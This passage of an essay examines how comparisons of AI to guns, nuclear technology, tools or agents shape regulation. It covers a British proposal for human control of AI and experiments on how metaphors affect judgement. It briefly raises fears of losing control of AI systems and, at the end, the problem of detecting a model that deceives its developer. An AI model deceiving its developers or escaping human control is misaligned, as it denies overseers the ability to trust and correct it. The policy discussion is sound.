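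Altman and Brockman fear losing control of the system itself, which is a reason to see it as an actor. But the remedy they propose, a safety demonstration before each step, is closer to nuclear reactor licensing. Kaplan disputes the measurement more than the fear.

Also on 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The call for human control assumes that AI could become an actor, since governments do not ask each other for the same promise about rifles. Disclosure and independent checks are typical of product regulation. Business Quarter reported that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI law, so the plan is not yet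 binding.

### Do comparisons change people's minds?

Dean and Wroe both compared AI to guns but wanted different rules. This suggests that people sometimes choose a comparison, or a version of it, to suit a policy they already favour. People can also hold several comparisons at once. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, likens AI to nuclear technology, the Industrial Revolution and earlier waves of computing. The nuclear comparison leads him to audits, incident reports and export controls, and the industrial one to retraining, wage insurance and competition policy. He regards these policies as complementary, with each comparison drawing attention to a different problem.

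In *AI is Like…* (2023), Matthijs Maas surveys 55 analogies for AI and argues that analogies can affect a technology at every stage from research to court rulings. He describes disputes about the internet in which the choice of analogy influenced the law. In these cases, though, it is hard to separate the effect of an analogy from the influence of the people who promoted it.

To test whether a comparison itself changes what people propose, experimenters can give similar people different wordings. In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky had several hundred people read about rising crime in an imaginary city. The crime figures were the same for everyone, but some read that crime was a beast preying on the city and others that it was a virus infecting the city. Those who read about a beast were about 18 percentage points more likely to propose stronger enforcement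 rather than social reform. But Gerard Steen and colleagues found no effect of the metaphor in four follow-up experiments published in 2014.

Research on AI has mostly measured attitudes to the technology. In two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, Markus Langer and colleagues (2022) varied the name of an automated decision system. Whether they called it an algorithm, a computer program or artificial intelligence affected how complex people thought it was and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from a representative sample of Americans. The metaphors people chose predicted their trust in AI and their willingness to use it, but their trust could have shaped the metaphors they chose.

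An experiment by Ziv Epstein and colleagues (2020) is the most relevant to the worry about excusing companies. Participants read a description of an artwork made with AI that presented the AI as either a tool or an agent. Those who read the agent version assigned less responsibility to the artist who used the system and more to the technologist who developed it. If the same is true of harm, calling AI an agent may excuse operators more than developers. But judgements about art may not carry over to cyberattacks, and none of these AI studies measured support for particular laws.

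A comparison may have a more dependable effect once it is part of the law, because it helps determine which officials are in charge. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues cite Bitcoin, which American law treats as property for tax purposes and as a commodity for market regulation. Each classification brings in a different agency. The federal government treats advanced AI models as a security matter and has the National Security Agency test their hacking ability. New York put its Department of Financial Services, which normally supervises banks and insurers, in charge of its AI law. Neither agency was set up to find out whether a model is deceiving its developer.
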